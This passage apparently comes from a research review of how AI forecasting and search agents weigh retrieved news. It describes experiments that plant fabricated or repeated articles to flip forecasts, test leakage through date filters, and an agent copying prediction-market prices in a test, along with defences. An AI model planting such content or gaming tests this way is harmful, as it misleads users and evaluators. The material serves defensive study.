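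Sometimes the published forecasts were all wrong. The models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. Industry forecasts were well above that figure, and the models that found lower forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes. The film took $43.1 million, less than anyone had publicly forecast. No weighting of those forecasts would have produced the right number, but a model that had looked up how often such forecasts miss might have given a chance below 99%.

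The results by field partly match Karkar and Chopra's. In both tests, news helped with finance but not with geopolitics. Wang and colleagues think it may not have helped with geopolitics because coverage of the subject is largely commentary and competing predictions. That would be the most direct sign that reading forecasts can hurt, but the result rests on 15 questions and they didn't test the explanation. The losses in technology and entertainment didn't recur. Searching both the archive and the web raised scores by more than five points in technology and in culture, the nearest equivalent to entertainment.

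### When the test gives away the answer

Testing a forecaster on past events is quick because the answers are already known, but the search tool may return pages written after those events. *ForecastGym* (2026) checked three search services that offer date filters, and all three let later material through. One attached no dates to its results. Exa blocked pages with a late date but let through all undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. On Serper, 12% of the filtered results still carried a date after the cutoff.

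These leaks can make a model seem much better at forecasting than it is. With filtered results from Exa, Gemini got a Brier score of 0.080, far better than any model or the prediction market scored on events that had not yet happened.

Karkar and Chopra also used Exa. They removed the late articles they noticed, but undated ones may have remained. *ForecastGym* found that leaked pages were mostly final scores, earnings releases and lists of product changes. Karkar and Chopra found that news helped most in sports and finance, so leaks may explain some of those gains. Leaks can't easily explain the losses, because a page that gives the answer should make a model more accurate.

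Retrieved pages may not improve a model's forecasts if they contain no information from after the cutoff date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), forecasts made with such pages had a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better), the same as forecasts made without any pages. The score was 0.108 when the pages leaked heavily.

Wang and colleagues' results hold up better. Their archive contains only pages that a program had saved before 1 July, and it produced about four-fifths of the gain on its own. For the web searches, a separate model checked each page and withheld 16% of them. These precautions also removed sidebars, live updates and pages with unclear dates, all of which an agent has to handle itself in ordinary browsing. In *ForecastGym*, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for pages about an upcoming match.

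Other leaks are harder to filter out. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page was old, later events had probably affected the ranking. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a test in 2025 includes only questions that can already be answered. If it asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

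An agent can also score well by copying other forecasters. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that had to predict whether someone would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. It first put the probability at 4%, because the word is uncommon. Then it found a high price for "yes" on the prediction market Polymarket and raised its forecast to 94%, and the answer was yes. Using the price was sensible if the goal was to help a user, since traders may have known something about the episode, but it is close to cheating in a test of the agent's own judgement. Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites for this reason.

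Even with those sites blocked, six of their eight models scored about as well as the market on the 54 questions that had a market price, and the best three were slightly ahead. In *ForecastGym*, no model beat the market on live questions, and extra evidence sometimes made forecasts worse. The two tests used different questions and not all the same models, so the gap between their results is weak evidence of whether agents have caught up with the market.

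### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed only the confidence of a forecast on a retrieved page. Wan and colleagues used real web text, but they asked about disputed facts and rewrote whole paragraphs. Ni changed a single sentence, but it was in a note about an exam question. Karkar and Chopra used real news about real forecasting questions, but they compared giving the model ten snippets with giving it none.

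A researcher could easily run the experiment by writing three versions of the airline article that differ only in whether the analyst calls completion this year "possible", "likely" or "certain", then asking a model for the probability that the merger goes through. Using a merger that is still pending would rule out leaks of the outcome.

Some difference between the versions would be reasonable, so the researcher would also need to vary what the article says about the analyst. If the article says the analyst calls every merger certain, the word "certain" shouldn't change the model's estimate.

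## What happens when the retrieved news is planted or repeated?

In experiments, one invented news article can reverse most of the forecasts that disagree with it, and some models believe a claim more readily after reading several copies of the same report. But nearly all the planted articles described events that never happened, so the experiments measure trust in retrieved content in general more than trust in predictions.

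### One invented article

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested AI forecasters that read news before they answer. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic figures. For each question, they wrote one false article supporting a particular outcome, put it first among five retrieved passages, and compared the forecast with one made without the false article.

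Among forecasts that had opposed the false article, 82% on share questions and 74% on prediction-market questions switched to its side. Some would have switched anyway, because a model's forecasts vary from run to run. When the researchers repeated the share questions without a false article, 17% of those forecasts reversed. The false articles had the least effect on sports questions (51% reversed) and the most on politics questions (88%).

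In one case, a system's average forecast for Disney's shares over five days went from a 1.4% rise to a 2.4% fall after its search found an invented report that regulators had fined the company $2.5 billion.

A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions about shares and 17% of those on prediction-market questions, while the false articles changed 64% and 52%. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the invented claim caused most of the effect, not the presence of a new document. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that models give more weight to false news than to true news. Each false article reported an event that bore directly on the question, and most real articles contain nothing so important. A genuine report of a $2.5 billion fine might have changed the Disney forecast just as much.

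The models mostly adopted the guesses of whoever planted the false articles, but a developer who checked only average accuracy would have missed this. On the share questions, the models were right about the direction 48% of the time without the false article and 52% with it. When the article pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it happened to point the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%.

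A planted article can only have this effect if the agent finds it. On a set of 60 share questions, a forecaster that searched once found the planted article in 17% of runs. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions. Both run many searches with different wording, as deep research tools do, and they found the article in 88% and 90% of runs. However, each archive held fewer than 5,000 passages, and a planted article would compete with far more text on the open web.

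Reading more passages also reduces a false article's influence. Each agent in the AIA Forecaster read about 22 passages instead of five, and when the system had the article, it reversed 54% of the forecasts that the article opposed, compared with 80% for single-search forecasters using the same models. The result depended heavily on the model, and the AIA Forecaster reversed 96% when it used Grok 4.20.

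### Why noticing weak sourcing didn't help

Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false articles, but also 46% of the genuine passages. The share of genuine passages flagged ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The models therefore flag fabricated passages at only about 2.1 times the rate they flag real ones. If 1% of passages were fabricated, about 98% of the flags would be wrong. Zhang and Stadie slightly overstate the problem when they say that the models can't tell invented news from real news. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, though a browsing agent isn't told how many passages are fabricated.

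The models rarely mentioned doubts while forecasting. In single-search forecasts, 95% of the written explanations relied on the invented event and 6% questioned it, even though the instructions warned that the evidence might be unreliable. The instructions also limited each explanation to two or three sentences, which left little room for doubts that didn't change the answer.

In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents make forecasts, then a supervisor reads them and runs a few more searches. In 29% of the runs with a false article, the supervisor noted that the event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. But the system replaces the agents' average with the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. Doubt about a source tends to lower confidence, so the system usually kept the agents' average, which was already based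 on the false article.

Giving the supervisor more authority might not have fixed this. In a test where the system did its own searching, the supervisor overruled the agents in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the false article.

The same gap between noticing and acting appeared when the researchers supplied two false articles that contradicted each other. The models' explanations mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, but none of the 614 explanations expressed uncertainty about the direction. The typical forecast was almost twice as large as it had been without either article. An agent that finds two confident analysts who disagree might also side with one instead of becoming less confident, though this experiment used conflicting events rather than conflicting predictions.

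### Small models and the amount of news

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a similar test on small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters), using 500 questions with known answers and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. In one version of the system, a single false article moved 56% of the forecasts that opposed it across the 50% line, and ten moved 89%. Five balanced articles on the same subject also moved 30% of these forecasts up across the line, so some of the effect came simply from adding relevant text.

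Five false articles raised the average forecast by about 21 percentage points, regardless of whether they carried the names of major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets that appeared most often in the collection.

This may have more to do with the system's design than with how models weigh publishers. Before the forecast, the system condensed each article into bullet points. The instructions for that step listed observations, data, predictions and analysis, but not the source. The publisher's name could easily have disappeared there, as an analyst's name can when an agent takes notes. By contrast, Schuster and colleagues found that models did prefer some kinds of source when directly comparing two conflicting tables.

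Even when all the news was genuine, the average forecast was 20% when the system found no relevant articles and 46% when it found three to five, though only 15% of the events in the test happened. Likelier events may attract more coverage, which could explain part of the increase from 20% to 46%. But the five balanced articles also raised average forecasts by 3 to 7 points, so the models apparently treated coverage itself as a sign that an event would happen.

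One model's Brier score worsened from 0.16 without news to 0.25 with it. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.13. Current large models generally forecast better after searching, so this is probably a weakness of small or older models.

Lu and Zhang also tried a prompt that stressed base rates and warned against speculative or single-source reports. The Brier score improved from 0.25 to 0.18, but the forecasts were no more resistant to false articles. Five false articles flipped 77% of the forecasts they contradicted, compared with 74% under the ordinary prompt. The new version also kept fewer articles, so the false ones made up a larger share of what the model read. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the stricter selection.

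The wording of the prompt may also explain the result. It instructed the model to move far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments. The false articles claimed to report such developments, so a model could follow the prompt perfectly and still make the wrong forecast.

### When the true answer was easy to find

Zhang and Stadie's models could check an invented fine only by noticing that nobody else had reported it. In other tests, one false document did great damage even when agents had plenty of accurate sources.

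In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four miniature internets about invented people, companies and laws, with 15,476 articles in total. Agents could search and read without limit, and were told to be sceptical and compare sources. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks in which the agent had to work out the answer from several records, such as certificates and delivery logs. It then added one document that directly stated a wrong answer.

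| Test | Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Web | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| Synthetic Web | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| Synthetic Web | o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| Synthetic Web | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| DRNOISE | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DRNOISE | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| DRNOISE | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |

The agents didn't search more in response to the conflict. GPT-5 used its search and reading tools 6.5 times per question without the false article and 6.6 times with it, and its stated confidence stayed high. GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.1 searches to 4.5. People who answered 50 of the Synthetic Web questions with the same tools got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it. The sample is small, but it shows that the questions were answerable.

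GPT-5.4 failed mainly because it stopped searching too soon. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, together with the false document, it got 91 of the 100 tasks right. Among tasks it could otherwise do, GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer less often when it came from an anonymous forum post (54%) than from a trade publication (84%) or an official audit report (83%). The forum post was also hedged, so either the source or the wording could explain the difference.

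Models released since then still have the problem, though the figures aren't directly comparable. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 answered 90 questions with and without search results. When the results contained a wrong answer, the models switched to it on 33% to 40% of the questions they had got right without searching. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or the other models that did best in recent forecasting tests.

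Suspicion can also lead an agent to withhold good answers. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) gave 12 search agents accurate documents that looked as if they came from disreputable websites. Search-R1, a small open agent, ignored the warning signs and stayed at about 80% correct. GPT-5-mini, on its lowest reasoning setting, declined to answer 22.5% of the time, up from 14%. Its caution was reasonable, but the documents supported answers that it withheld.

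### Copies of one report

News is often repeated even when nobody has planted it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because their sample left out most of the collection. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndicated content. One analyst's forecast in an agency story can therefore look like the view of a dozen newspapers.

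Metales and colleagues then tested whether models count such copies as confirmation. They showed four models false claims about invented people, either in one report or in three identical reports under different outlets' names:

| Model | Believed one report | Believed three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% |

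The increases for the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, were clearly a mistake, because a copied report adds no evidence. The increases for the Gemini models were small enough to be due to chance, and a single report already had almost the full effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Telling the models that all three reports were reprints of one story barely affected the small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and accepted none of the claims, including true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims from a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, rather than as a reason to count the three reports as one.

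Most models may handle exact copies better than rewritten stories. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most of the models it tested gave exact repetitions much less weight than separate messages. Metales and colleagues tried to detect rewritten stories by checking whether the later article introduced new names, dates or figures. This caught only 17% of 63 pairs of real articles that drew on the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. An agent could easily count two articles based on one airline press release as independent reports.

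### Is it wrong to believe plausible news?

One could reply that the models in these experiments often did what a sensible reader would do. Most news reports of large fines are true, so a model with no other source on events after its training ended should usually believe such a report and change its forecast. Metales and colleagues' results support part of this reply. Their models believed true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the models had nothing except the reports to tell the two apart.

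In one of Lu and Zhang's examples, a model read five false articles and raised its estimate that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. A change this large can be reasonable, because one of the articles reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy. Anyone who believed that report should also have ended up near 95%.

The lack of other coverage is also evidence, but how much weight it deserves depends on how common fabrications are. Suppose that 1% of reports like the one about Disney are invented, and that other outlets quickly cover 90% of real fines that large. If an agent searches and finds no other coverage, the chance that the fine is real falls from 99% to about 91%, so the agent should still mostly believe the report. If 10% of such reports are invented, the chance falls from 90% to 47%, and the agent shouldn't base a forecast on the report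 without saying so. Fabrications are probably more common where someone could make money by moving a price.

So a model that reverses its forecast hasn't necessarily reasoned badly, and the 82% shouldn't be read as the share of cases in which one did. The better criticism is that the systems didn't look for confirmation or tell the user that the new forecast rested on one report. The reply also fails for Synthetic Web and DRNOISE, where the agents had other sources and could have found the right answer.

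### Invented events and invented forecasts

If an agent reads that the regulator has approved the airline merger, and has good reason to believe the report, it should consider the merger much more likely. An article quoting an analyst who is certain of approval should raise its estimate only slightly, even if the quotation is real. An agent could be too trusting of reported events and still weigh predictions correctly.

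Zhang and Stadie's articles about shares contained no forecasts. Their prediction-market articles could quote the expectations of invented sources but couldn't state the result. In a further test on the share questions, articles that stated the conclusion changed the decision 7 percentage points more often. This is the closest this research comes to measuring the effect of a planted prediction, and it suggests that most of the effect came from the invented event. An article that contained only a prediction might have a larger or smaller effect.

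DRNOISE gives a less direct reason to worry about predictions. Its false documents answered the question in one sentence, while the truth had to be worked out from several records. A confident prediction about the merger can also answer the question in one sentence, while the agent has to gather the base rate, the vote and the regulator's timetable from several pages. If agents stop searching when they find something that looks like an answer, a forecast could mislead them even if nobody planted it.

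### What the defences cost

Zhang and Stadie tested two ways to protect a forecaster. In *filtering*, the model discards any retrieved passage it classifies as fabricated. In *splitting*, the system divides its news archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each and takes the median, so one false article can affect only one of the eight forecasts.

Both worked against a single article. Filtering cut reversals from 74% to 23%, and splitting cut them from 82% to 14%, close to the rate when there was no false article at all. The two together also held up against small numbers of false articles, but the protection weakened as the number grew. The costs appeared on ordinary days, when nobody had planted anything:

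| | Filtering | Splitting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed with no false article present | 27% | 21% | 29% |
| Decisions changed by rerunning the unprotected system | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| Genuine passages discarded | 34% | None | 39% |
| Model calls per forecast | 6 | 8 | 48 |

Once the second row is subtracted, filtering itself accounts for about 9 of its 27 points, splitting for about 12 of its 21, and the combination for about 20 of its 29. Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy, but the unprotected models had predicted the direction of share prices correctly only about half the time, so they had little accuracy to lose.

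Filtering does the most harm to the newest information. It discarded 47% of the fresh genuine articles in the control test, because a model can't confirm events from after its training. Someone who asks what is going on with the two airlines mostly wants recent news. Splitting kept the fresh articles but reduced their effect by about a third, since a real development that only one outlet had reported could also reach only one of the eight forecasts.

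Splitting an archive also requires control over the search index, which an agent that searches the open web doesn't have. Lu and Zhang tried a version that such an agent could use. Their system made a separate forecast from each retrieved article, plus one without any article, and took the median. One false article moved the average forecast by 3 percentage points, and five moved it by 13 because five were often the majority.

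That version also improved ordinary forecasts, cutting the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.22, probably because the small model no longer raised its estimate whenever it saw more coverage. A stronger model might lose more from reading each page separately, because it couldn't combine evidence across pages, such as a report that the regulator has opened an investigation and the regulator's record on similar mergers.

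In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues removed copies by showing models only the earliest report from each group. The models' acceptance rate fell by 10 to 24 percentage points for false claims that someone had spread by copying, and by at most about 4 points for true claims. Removing copies did not help against false claims that appeared only once.

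## What can developers do about it?

A developer can make an agent record the source of each claim as it reads, trace repeated claims to their origin, and keep its own estimate separate from other people's forecasts when it writes. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, and some worked well while others barely helped. Nobody seems to have tested the full procedure on forecasts.

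### Reading: keep the speaker with the claim

The notes in QUEST and MuninAI have no field for a speaker, so the simplest fix is to add one. A good record of the airline analyst's forecast would include the original words, the speaker (an unnamed analyst), the date (12 May), the claim type (forecast), the evidence given (none) and the date it can be checked (31 December).

Extra fields like these can make a large difference, as the sourcing label in Jiao and colleagues' test did.

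How an agent describes a speaker matters too. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a guide from the BBC and the EBU, describes an answer in which Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits. The commentator was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. An agent that records only "commentator" can't take the speaker's connections into account later.

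Some researchers want to label opinions even earlier, when a system builds its search index. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue that search systems for language models wrongly treat every question as having one right answer. Of the 36 test sets they surveyed, only one measured how well a system summarises opinions. In their own system, a model splits each document by subject, then labels each opinion with its strength, some facts about its author, and whether it rests on personal experience, anecdote or data.

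They tried this on posts by online sellers and on hotel reviews. The mix of positive and negative opinions that the system retrieved was 18% to 48% closer to the mix in the whole collection. Five colleagues compared 48 pairs of answers and preferred the new system's answer in 79% of them. But much of the gain seems to come from splitting documents by subject. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, splitting alone retrieved a wider range of opinions than splitting and labelling together.

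The argument works better for questions about what analysts expect than for questions about what will happen. Representing opinions in proportion to how often they appear would count the same analyst again with every reprint. The system also treats opinions as fixed over time, which is a poor assumption for forecasts. But the label for the kind of evidence is well worth copying.

Labels can be wrong. If an agent fills in each of four fields correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 81% of its records will be fully correct. A forecast labeled as a reported fact may do more harm than one with no label, because the agent will rely on that label in later steps. The best protection is to keep the original words beside the labels, so that the agent can catch the mistake later, and to let it leave a field blank. Keeping the original words takes up more of the agent's limited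 working context. An agent on the open web also has to label pages as it opens them, whereas Agrawal and colleagues could label their collection once in advance.

### Comparison: find the origin and check the date

Before an agent counts a second article as support for a claim, it should find out where that article got the claim. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) tested OpenAI's deep research tool on six questions soon after its launch. One question was where a widely repeated projection of the cost of cybercrime originally came from. The tool found the original document, from CyberSecurity Ventures, but credited the projection to the statistics site Statista.

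On another question, the tool gave 17.5% as the best score on a benchmark, when the right answer was 34.5%. According to FutureSearch, it chose a figure that several sources gave instead of the most recent one. Six questions are too few to show how often such mistakes happen, and newer tools may make fewer of them.

Republished news agency stories cause a similar problem. Yezza and colleagues report that Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from agencies.

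Checking whether a forecast's date has passed is easier, because ordinary software can compare two dates. In June 2025, Copilot gave February 2025 as the expected return date for two NASA astronauts who were already back on Earth. A program could have flagged the old date and made the agent run one more search to find the outcome.

If that search finds nothing, the agent should say so rather than guess. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it answered that, according to the website, he hadn't.

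### Training agents to search past repetition

An agent can't trace a claim to its origin if it stops searching too early, and seeing the claim repeated makes it stop early. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) gave search agents questions that take several steps to answer, such as where a film's director was born. One Wikipedia page stated the answer. The researchers then added up to eight pages that gave the same false answer in different words. With eight added, the agents abandoned 58% to 73% of the answers they had otherwise got right.

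When the agents found the original page, they switched to the false answer 25% to 34% of the time with eight false pages, about as often as with one. When they didn't find it, they switched 70% to 85% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because the original page is easier to find for easier questions. But the agents also searched less when false pages were present, because they stopped once a page stated an answer.

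EchoSpec trains an agent to keep looking. First, a larger model solves practice questions with a hint that names the right pages. The researchers remove the hint and use the successful searches as examples for the smaller agent. The agent then practises on its own and receives these rewards:

- 1 point for a right answer after finding the original page, or 0.25 for a right answer without finding it
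- 1 point for declining to answer when the researchers have deleted the evidence
- 0 points for declining when the evidence is available
- minus λ points for a wrong answer

It also gets a bonus for finding useful pages, whatever it answers.

The value of λ determines how sure the agent should be before it answers. Suppose the agent has found the original page and has a probability p of being right. Its average score is p − λ(1 − p) if it answers and 0 if it declines, so answering is better when p is above λ / (1 + λ). Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which puts the threshold at about 9%. This is very low, since the agent gains on average from an answer that is 90% likely to be wrong. A threshold of 50% would need a λ of 1, and 90% would need a λ of 9.

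The researchers compared EchoSpec with several other defences for the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows what happened with eight false pages:

| Defence | Right answers that switched to the false one | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5.5% |
| A prompt warning the agent | 61% | 4.7% |
| Removing near-copies | 63% | 4.8% |
| Grouping pages with similar structure | 59% | 5.8% |
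| Discarding clusters of similar pages (TrustRAG) | 23% | 9.4% |
| EchoSpec | 29% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec and TrustRAG | 13% | 19.0% |

Removing near-copies didn't help, because the false pages were paraphrases. Metales and colleagues had more success with real news, where many copies are almost identical. TrustRAG prevented more switches than EchoSpec, but the agent answered fewer questions correctly with it, because discarding false pages doesn't by itself find the true one. The two methods worked best together.

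The questions were hard, so a score of 19% is not as poor as it sounds. In the first experiment, agents got only 17% to 26% of them right even without any false pages.

EchoSpec's main drawback is that the agent often declines to answer when it shouldn't. It declined 28% of questions when the evidence was still available and 38% when the researchers had deleted it. Ordinary training was still worse. When Yang and colleagues rewarded the same model only for right answers, it switched to the false answer more often (68%) and almost never declined.

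In the airline case, this training would help most with the question "Has the merger gone through?", which an agent can answer from a single page. An agent shouldn't refuse to forecast whether the merger will go through just because no page can settle it. To train forecasting, a developer could have the agent state probabilities and reward it for a low Brier score once the outcomes are known.

### Reputation and evidence

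A developer might instead tell the agent which sources to trust. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave fact-checking models a claim and several pieces of evidence, with each source labelled as high or low trust. They then tested the labels' effect by swapping them without changing the text. They argue that labels should affect a model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but that the evidence should decide the verdict.

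The models' confidence and requests for evidence nearly always changed in the intended direction. But swapping the trust labels also changed 4% to 23% of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to half of those from a model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking. In one example, two figures from the US immigration agency ICE supported a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. The model accepted the claim with 95% confidence when the figures had high-trust labels, but answered that there wasn't enough information when they had low-trust labels.

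Stating the rule in the prompt made this worse, raising the share of changed verdicts from 9% to 20% for one small model. The prompt also advised models to ask for more evidence if they had only low-trust sources. The models may have been following that advice, since nearly all the changes were to or from "not enough information".

Training helped slightly. Su and colleagues showed the model each practice claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded it for giving the same verdict both times. The share of verdicts that changed fell from 8.9% to 7.8% in a model with 4 billion parameters, but the method had no detectable effect in one with 8 billion. It also didn't reduce the most serious errors, in which a model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim.

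These results support the objection that reputation is a poor substitute for evidence, at least when the evidence is available. But forecasts often come without any. The airline analyst gives no reason for saying "certain", so the agent has little to go on except the analyst's track record, and it should let that record change its estimate.

When a newspaper quotes an analyst as saying that a merger is certain to be completed, the newspaper's record of accurate reporting is a good reason to believe that the analyst said so, but hardly any reason to believe that the merger will happen. Developers should therefore store the outlet's reliability and the forecaster's record in separate fields, and use only the forecaster's record to adjust the forecast.

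### Writing: attribute first, then estimate

The agent's answer should name the forecaster, keep the forecaster's degree of certainty and give the agent's own estimate in a separate sentence. A prompt can only partly ensure this, since the warning in the clinical test helped but left many errors. A developer can add a final check that compares each claim in the draft with its record, including the speaker and the date.

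The agent's own estimate also needs words that match it. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a method for this. Its most successful version works in four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 20 times and count how many answers agree.
2. Correct that share using earlier questions with known answers.
3. Look up phrases that convey the corrected probability to readers.
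4. Have a model rewrite the answer with those phrases.

Suppose 19 of the 20 answers agree, which gives a raw confidence of 95%. If the model has been overconfident on earlier questions, the correction might halve the logarithm of the odds. That would change odds of 19 to 1 into about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. "Likely" might then replace "almost certainly" in the final answer.

On three sets of questions, this version reduced the gap between how sure the answers sounded and how often they were right by an average of 45% to 59%. The overall method also did better than telling models to hedge. But three small language models stood in for human readers, and the questions had known answers. To fit the correction for forecasting, a developer would need many forecasts with known outcomes.

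The method takes a browsing agent a lot of computing time. If one deep research run takes 5 to 30 minutes, 20 runs take 100 minutes to 10 hours. The agent could search once and repeat only the final estimate, but all 20 estimates would then rely on the same pages. If those pages all quoted one overconfident analyst, the estimates might agree and still be wrong.

A developer should also apply this method only to the agent's own claims, and leave the analyst's "certain" as it is.

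### The airline article from start to finish

Suppose a user asks on 1 October, "Will the two airlines merge this year?" The agent finds the article from 12 May and three newer ones. A July article repeats the analyst's forecast and names the analyst. An August article reports that the regulator has opened a full investigation. The newest article reports that shareholders approved the merger on 30 September.

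The agent records the five claims in the May article and checks them against the newer pages:

| Claim in the May article | Claim type and speaker | Position on 1 October | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boards met on 3 May | Reported fact, the writer | Nobody disputes it | Leaves it out as old news |
| Shareholders vote on 30 September | Scheduled event, the writer | They approved the merger | Gives the result |
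| The boards have behaved arrogantly | Commentary, the writer | Still an opinion | Leaves it out |
| Completion this year is certain | Forecast, the analyst | Still open, but older than the investigation | Reports it with its date |
| The airlines will be one company by Christmas | Forecast, the writer | Still open, and seems to rely on the analyst | Leaves it out |

The July article adds no evidence about the merger, but the agent can use the analyst's name to look up a track record. Suppose the record gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in the earlier calculation, and the analyst's bank has no role in the deal. The investigation's ratio is still 0.25. If shareholders approve all the mergers that go through by the end of the year and 80% of those that don't, their approval has a ratio of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

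| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 15% |
| Analyst's forecast in May | 1.5 | 21% |
| Repeat of the forecast in July | 1 | 21% |
| Investigation in August | 0.25 | 6% |
| Shareholders' approval | 1.25 | 8% |

A prompt like Lu and Zhang's can remind the agent to start from the base rate. The 8% is less exact than it looks. With the earlier ranges for the base rate (10% to 30%) and the analyst's ratio (1 to 3), the result could be anywhere from 3% to 29%. The agent could then answer:

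> The merger probably won't go through this year. Shareholders approved it on 30 September, but the regulator opened a full investigation in August and I found no decision. One analyst called completion this year "certain" in May, before the investigation began. I estimate the chance at about 8%, with a plausible range of 3% to 29%, starting from the 15% of mergers at this stage that go through by the end of the year.

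A real answer would also name the analyst and link to the pages. If the user had asked what people were saying about the merger, the agent should have included the writer's forecast and the complaint about the boards.

### What OpenAI and the broadcasters ask for

When OpenAI launched its deep research tool in February 2025, it warned that the tool "may struggle with distinguishing authoritative information from rumors" and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. OpenAI expected both problems to improve quickly.

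OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published later that month, suggests one possible cause of the second problem. OpenAI trained the tool by grading its responses against known answers or lists of criteria. On a test of social bias, the tool got 95% of the clear questions right, but only 63% of those where it should have answered "unknown". Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small model. Before training that rewarded only right answers, the model declined 47% of questions when the evidence was missing. Afterward, it declined between 3% and 14%. OpenAI's training may have worked differently, since its criteria could have rewarded admissions of doubt.

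OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. In one example from the October 2025 version, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company. The approved answer declines to give direct financial advice but offers to look up analysts' reports and make the case for and against. An answer that only declines counts as a violation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The rule about premises could apply when a user asks which airline's shares to buy "now that the merger is certain".

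Companies that build on OpenAI's models may be able to turn some of this off. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override guidelines. Written rules also don't show how models behave in practice, and some models in Wang and colleagues' 2026 test still treated the rumour about India's test flight as true.

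The BBC and EBU toolkit is closer to the procedure for the airline article. Yezza and colleagues want assistants to attribute opinions, convey how much certainty a claim deserves, and separate other people's statements from their own. They criticise ChatGPT for speaking as if it were an expert when it told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics". An estimate that begins "My own estimate is" seems compatible with their rules, because the user can see whose it is.

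The toolkit has no separate category for forecasts, so a developer who follows it would still have to add one. The broadcasters have their own stake in these rules, because they don't want assistants to attribute other people's opinions to them, but on this subject their interests mostly match the user's.

Both sets of rules discourage unnecessary refusals. Yezza and colleagues count it as a failure that Copilot wouldn't discuss one of Norway's biggest news stories because the topic was "off-limits". A browsing agent that refused to discuss forecasts at all would fail in a similar way.

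### Hedging and direct answers

The procedure doesn't require a hedge in every sentence. In the answer about the airlines, the sentence about the shareholders' vote has none because it doesn't need one. If every sentence had a speaker, a date and a hedge, users couldn't easily see which doubts matter. The results from Yeh and colleagues are also evidence against hedging everything, since telling models to hedge worked less well than matching each phrase to a measured level of confidence.

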